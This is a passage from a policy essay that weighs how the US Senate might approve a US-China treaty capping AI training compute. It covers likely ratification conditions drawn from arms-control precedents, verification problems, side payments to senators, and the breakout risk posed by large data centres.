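Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, might support an AI treaty. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal sponsored a bill that would require federal testing of advanced AI systems, but he also introduced one to cut off American cooperation with China on AI. Supporting a treaty with Beijing would be a much bigger step.

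It is hard to predict whether Trump's signature would reassure senators. He opposes global rules, so sceptics of regulation could take his signature on a strict limit as a sign that something had convinced him. But he told Xi in Shenzhen that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A senator who distrusts China could suspect him of trading away an American advantage for farm exports. Schumer has pressed Trump to tighten controls on the AI chips China can buy, so the senators who most needed reassurance about China might include Democrats.

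Trump could probably win Senate consent to a given AI treaty with fewer concessions than a Democratic successor could. Many Republicans would follow their own president, and many Democrats already want some agreement. The larger obstacle is that he shows no sign of wanting such a treaty.

Expert endorsers are also harder to find. No institution has the standing on AI that the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories have on warheads. The intelligence agencies could testify about detecting secret data centres. Heads of AI companies know the technology best, and some have warned publicly that it could be catastrophic, but their support for a limit would be ambiguous because the limit would deprive their companies of future products while possibly protecting the leading companies' existing models from new competitors. Chemical companies were more convincing in 1997 because they volunteered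 for inspections and had less to gain from shutting out rivals.

### A treaty limiting training compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute provide a full draft of a treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. Their main tool is a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to produce a model.

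The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

To check compliance, governments would first use sales records, electricity use, intelligence and challenge inspections to locate the specialised chips that large training runs need. They would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. They would then monitor chips in known facilities to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

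Scher and colleagues also want to restrict some AI research. A treaty restricting what American scientists could study would invite a constitutional dispute and probably lose many votes. If negotiators therefore drop this provision, the treaty would limit only training, with inspections.

Hawks would have a strong argument against even this version, because an equal ceiling takes more from whoever is ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Bessent maintains that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A senator who agrees with him would see an equal limit as a unilateral concession.

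### The resolution senators would probably write

Senate staff tend to reuse language from earlier resolutions, so the likely conditions are easier to predict than the votes. The table contains drafts of nine conditions for the hypothetical treaty, all of them guesses based on the precedents named.

| Subject | Likely condition | Precedent | Effect on an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | No model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code or customer data may leave the country. If an inspector leaks them, the United States withholds half its contribution. | Chemical Weapons Convention, conditions 16 and 18 | Inspectors have to do their analysis inside the data centre. |
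| Warrants | If an owner refuses entry, the government gets a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection and an administrative one for a routine visit. | Chemical Weapons Convention, condition 28 | A judge could refuse, or take too long. |
| Intelligence | Officials remove anything that could reveal a source before sharing evidence. | Chemical Weapons Convention, condition 5 | It becomes harder to prove that a secret data centre exists. |
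| Harm to industry | The president certifies every year that the limit is not significantly harming legitimate business. | Chemical Weapons Convention, condition 9 | The president probably could not honestly sign. |
| Military uses | The president certifies that the treaty does not restrict how American forces use permitted models. | Chemical Weapons Convention, condition 26 | Little, unless senators extend it to training. |
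| Readiness | The government keeps the staff and equipment to resume large training runs promptly. | Limited Test Ban safeguards | Leaving the treaty becomes easier. |
| Compliance | The president reports every year on China, and consults the Senate if a violation threatens American security. | New START, conditions 1 and 10 | Officials do more work, and the president decides what counts as a threat. |
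| Interpretation | Terms such as "training run" keep the meaning that officials gave the Senate. | INF Treaty, the condition on interpretation | Old testimony may not fit new methods. |
| Changes | Any change to the limits needs the Senate's consent. | Chemical Weapons Convention, condition 6 | The limits could quickly go out of date. |

The condition on industry could end the treaty. Bill Clinton could make the same certification in 1997 because the chemicals concerned had little commercial use. But training advanced models is central to the business of the companies an AI treaty would regulate, and Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Negotiators would have to soften the wording. They might ask the president to certify that the limit was not hurting American companies more than Chinese ones, or borrow the New START formula that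 let officials explain a problem instead of certifying that there was none.

The rules on secrets and warrants could seriously weaken verification, though they look more routine. To work out how large a training run was, an inspector needs reliable records of what the chips did, and an operator can falsify records. Independent experts could examine copies abroad, but not if the data has to stay in the country. China would presumably claim the same right, so American inspectors would have to test Chinese records on equipment inside China.

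Delay also matters more for AI inspections than it did for chemical ones, because a chemical plant can leave traces after a cleanup, while a data centre operator might delete files before a judge issues a warrant. One solution would be a law requiring large data centres to preserve their records and accept inspections as a condition of operating, which the House would also have to pass.

A Senate condition on military uses would not weaken a limit on training if it only let the Pentagon use permitted models for any purpose. But if it let the Pentagon train larger models than the treaty allowed, China would demand the same exemption, and either government could then move a forbidden training run to a military site.

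The INF rule on interpretation could bind presidents to a definition that engineers soon made obsolete. Suppose officials testified that "training" meant the initial run that produces a model, and companies then found ways to get most of their improvement from practice after that run. A president who wanted to count that practice as training would first need a new treaty, a protocol or a law. An AI treaty would therefore need a broad definition from the start, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on for future weapons in 1988, and China would have to accept it too.

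### A limit that needs frequent changes

Nuclear treaties can keep the same warhead limits for years because those limits do not loosen with age, but a limit on training compute does. Scher and colleagues expect better methods and data to make models trained at 10²⁴ FLOP more capable, perhaps much more, and their draft allows later changes to the thresholds.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. The governments would then have to halve the compute limit every year to keep its effect the same. Multilateral treaties take an average of 3.8 years to get from signature to Senate approval, according to Kelley and Pevehouse's figures. By then, a training run at the original limit could achieve what would have taken about 14 times as much compute at signature. New START went from signature to vote in less than nine months, but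 even after a delay that short, a run at the limit could achieve what would have taken about 60% more compute at signature.

A better condition would approve a range in advance. For example, the executive council could move the limit between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP after notifying the Senate, but would need the Senate's consent to go outside that range. Senators who fear for American companies would want a vote before anyone tightened the limit, while those who fear AI would want one before anyone relaxed it. If both groups got their condition, any change to the limit would need another two-thirds vote.

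Congress could avoid the two-thirds vote by approving the agreement by ordinary joint resolution, as it did with the first limits on offensive missiles in 1972. If opponents filibustered, supporters would need 60 senators to end debate, which means four Republicans instead of 11. The resolution would also need a majority in the House, where Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats. Congress could also authorise adjustments in the same law. The president would still have to want the agreement, and senators have long insisted that arms limits should be treaties, which preserves their bargaining power.

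### Putting a price on the votes

Past bargains give a very wide range for what a president might have to spend. The best minimum estimate for New START was $4.1 billion over five years. That entire sum is less than 0.3% of the administration's $1.5 trillion defence request for 2027.

Jimmy Carter's offer to Sam Nunn was much larger, at about one extra percentage point of growth in defence spending each year. On a budget of $1.5 trillion, that would cost roughly $250 billion over five years, about 60 times the New START figure. Past deals are therefore a better guide to the kinds of things senators ask for than to how much they would cost.

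General defence spending would also be awkward to offer this Senate. Democrats have signalled that they will strongly oppose the $1.5 trillion request, according to the Arms Control Association. A president who increased the request to win over hawks could lose some of the 56, as Carter risked doing in 1979.

Funding for cyber defence is a more promising side payment. Bessent complains of Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and the Democrats warn in their letter of AI-enabled attacks. Money to protect hospitals, power grids and military networks would address a fear that both sides share, and most of it would not have to be spent on large clusters of chips. Better intelligence on Chinese data centres would help the treaty even more, because it would make cheating easier to catch. Doves could support both without feeling that they had undone the limit.

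The government could pay to build permitted AI models into logistics, surveillance or weapons, which would appeal to some members of the Armed Services Committee. But the senators who signed Van Hollen's letter were particularly concerned about AI in military systems, so keeping their votes might require firm rules on human control.

A senator might also ask for power plants, transmission lines or data centres at home. Data centres could appeal to senators from many states, as the planned uranium plant may have appealed to Tennessee's senators in 2010. A company that had lost its training business might also welcome help running existing models. This is probably the easiest side payment to win support for and the most dangerous to the treaty.

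Tighter controls on chip exports would cost the Treasury almost nothing, and Schumer already wants them. However, the burden would fall on China, the other party to the treaty. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Barack Obama promised to spend more on American forces, but Beijing could well refuse a treaty that came with new restrictions on its own industry. The evidence from November is mixed. The Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still agreed to the guardrails, but they required very little of him. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own. If so, export controls may gradually hurt China less and become less valuable to hawks.

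Companies might ask for a federal law overriding state AI laws in return for accepting the treaty. This would cost no public money and would not weaken a limit on training. It could still lose votes, since in July 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Van Hollen and his colleagues also insisted that talks with China should not delay stronger safeguards at home. Senators might accept an override that covered only the large training runs the treaty regulated, even if they rejected a general one.

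### When the side payment helps a country leave

Obama could pay for modernization without undermining New START, because the new weapons would still have to stay within the treaty's limits.

Computing capacity is different, because the same chips can run permitted models one day and train a forbidden one the next. The time a training run takes is

time = F / (N × r)

where F is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, and r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. Suppose a country leaves the treaty and starts a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, on chips that each manage 10¹⁵ operations per second. With 100,000 chips the run takes about 116 days. With a million it takes less than 12.

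If the other country needs a month to notice and decide what to do, the run in the slower case is about a quarter finished by then, which leaves time to negotiate or start a rival run. In the faster case, the run ended more than two weeks earlier. If a president won over a few senators by offering a data centre programme that multiplied capacity by ten, the programme would remove most of the warning time that made the treaty safe.

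Hawks could reply that spare capacity is insurance against cheating. If China knew the United States could resume training within days, it would have less to gain by breaking the treaty, and senators would have less to fear from trusting China. The State Department made a similar argument in 2010 about the warheads the United States could put back on its missiles.

That argument is weaker for AI than it was for missiles. A country that added warheads first would still face an opponent able to retaliate, so a lead of a few weeks gave it little advantage. Some people expect a short lead in AI to be decisive, especially if a new model can speed up research on its successor. If they are right, each country's insurance would look to the other like preparation to race ahead, and both would have a reason to leave the treaty first.

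Nuclear weapons differ only in degree. A new warhead factory also makes it easier to expand after a treaty ends, and the programmes promised in 2010 outlived New START. But a factory takes years to build up an arsenal, while an operator can repurpose a data centre just by giving it new instructions.

A president could reduce the danger by offering senators funding for other things, such as cyber defence or better monitoring. If senators insisted on data centres, the resolution could require inspectors to have working access before the chips arrived. If Congress funded data centres before the vote and the treaty then failed, as SALT II did after Carter had raised defence spending, the United States would have more capacity to train advanced models and no treaty limit on using it.

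### Why the nuclear record may be a poor guide

This comparison draws on very few cases. Only New START has a reasonably clear figure for the extra spending that helped secure Senate approval, and only the Chemical Weapons Convention involved inspecting a large private industry. A pattern across two or three bargains may reflect how a few people, such as Jon Kyl and Jesse Helms, tended to negotiate.

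The commercial stakes are also much larger. Nuclear treaties barely affected private businesses other than defence contractors, whom presidents could compensate with other orders. The chemical industry gave up little that it wanted to sell when it backed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Companies that depend on training ever larger models would give up much more. If they opposed an AI treaty, the closest precedent might be the campaign against the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

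Nuclear treaties also didn't usually require the United States to give up a clear lead in an important new technology. Some hawks could accept them because the two sides were roughly equal, or because the Soviets gave up more. A senator who believes that AI will decide which country dominates the century may reject an AI treaty no matter what the president offers in return.

Fear of AI itself could instead reduce the concessions senators demand. A nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly because of what people might do with it, but senators might come to see an advanced AI as dangerous even in American hands, so a mutual limit would benefit the United States directly. A serious accident could make that view common within weeks. A treaty might then pass easily with no side payments, as some nuclear treaties did, though for a different reason. Senators' demands could therefore drop from impossibly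 high to almost nothing without passing through the range in which Carter and Obama bargained.

These objections greatly weaken any forecast in dollars. They do less to weaken the forecast of what the resolution would contain, because whatever the treaty limits, approval will still take a two-thirds vote, conditions will still take a simple majority, and staff will still copy from the same old texts. It would be surprising if senators approved foreign inspections of American data centres without provisions on warrants and trade secrets. Whether 11 Republicans would then vote yes, and what they would want in return, is much closer to a guess.
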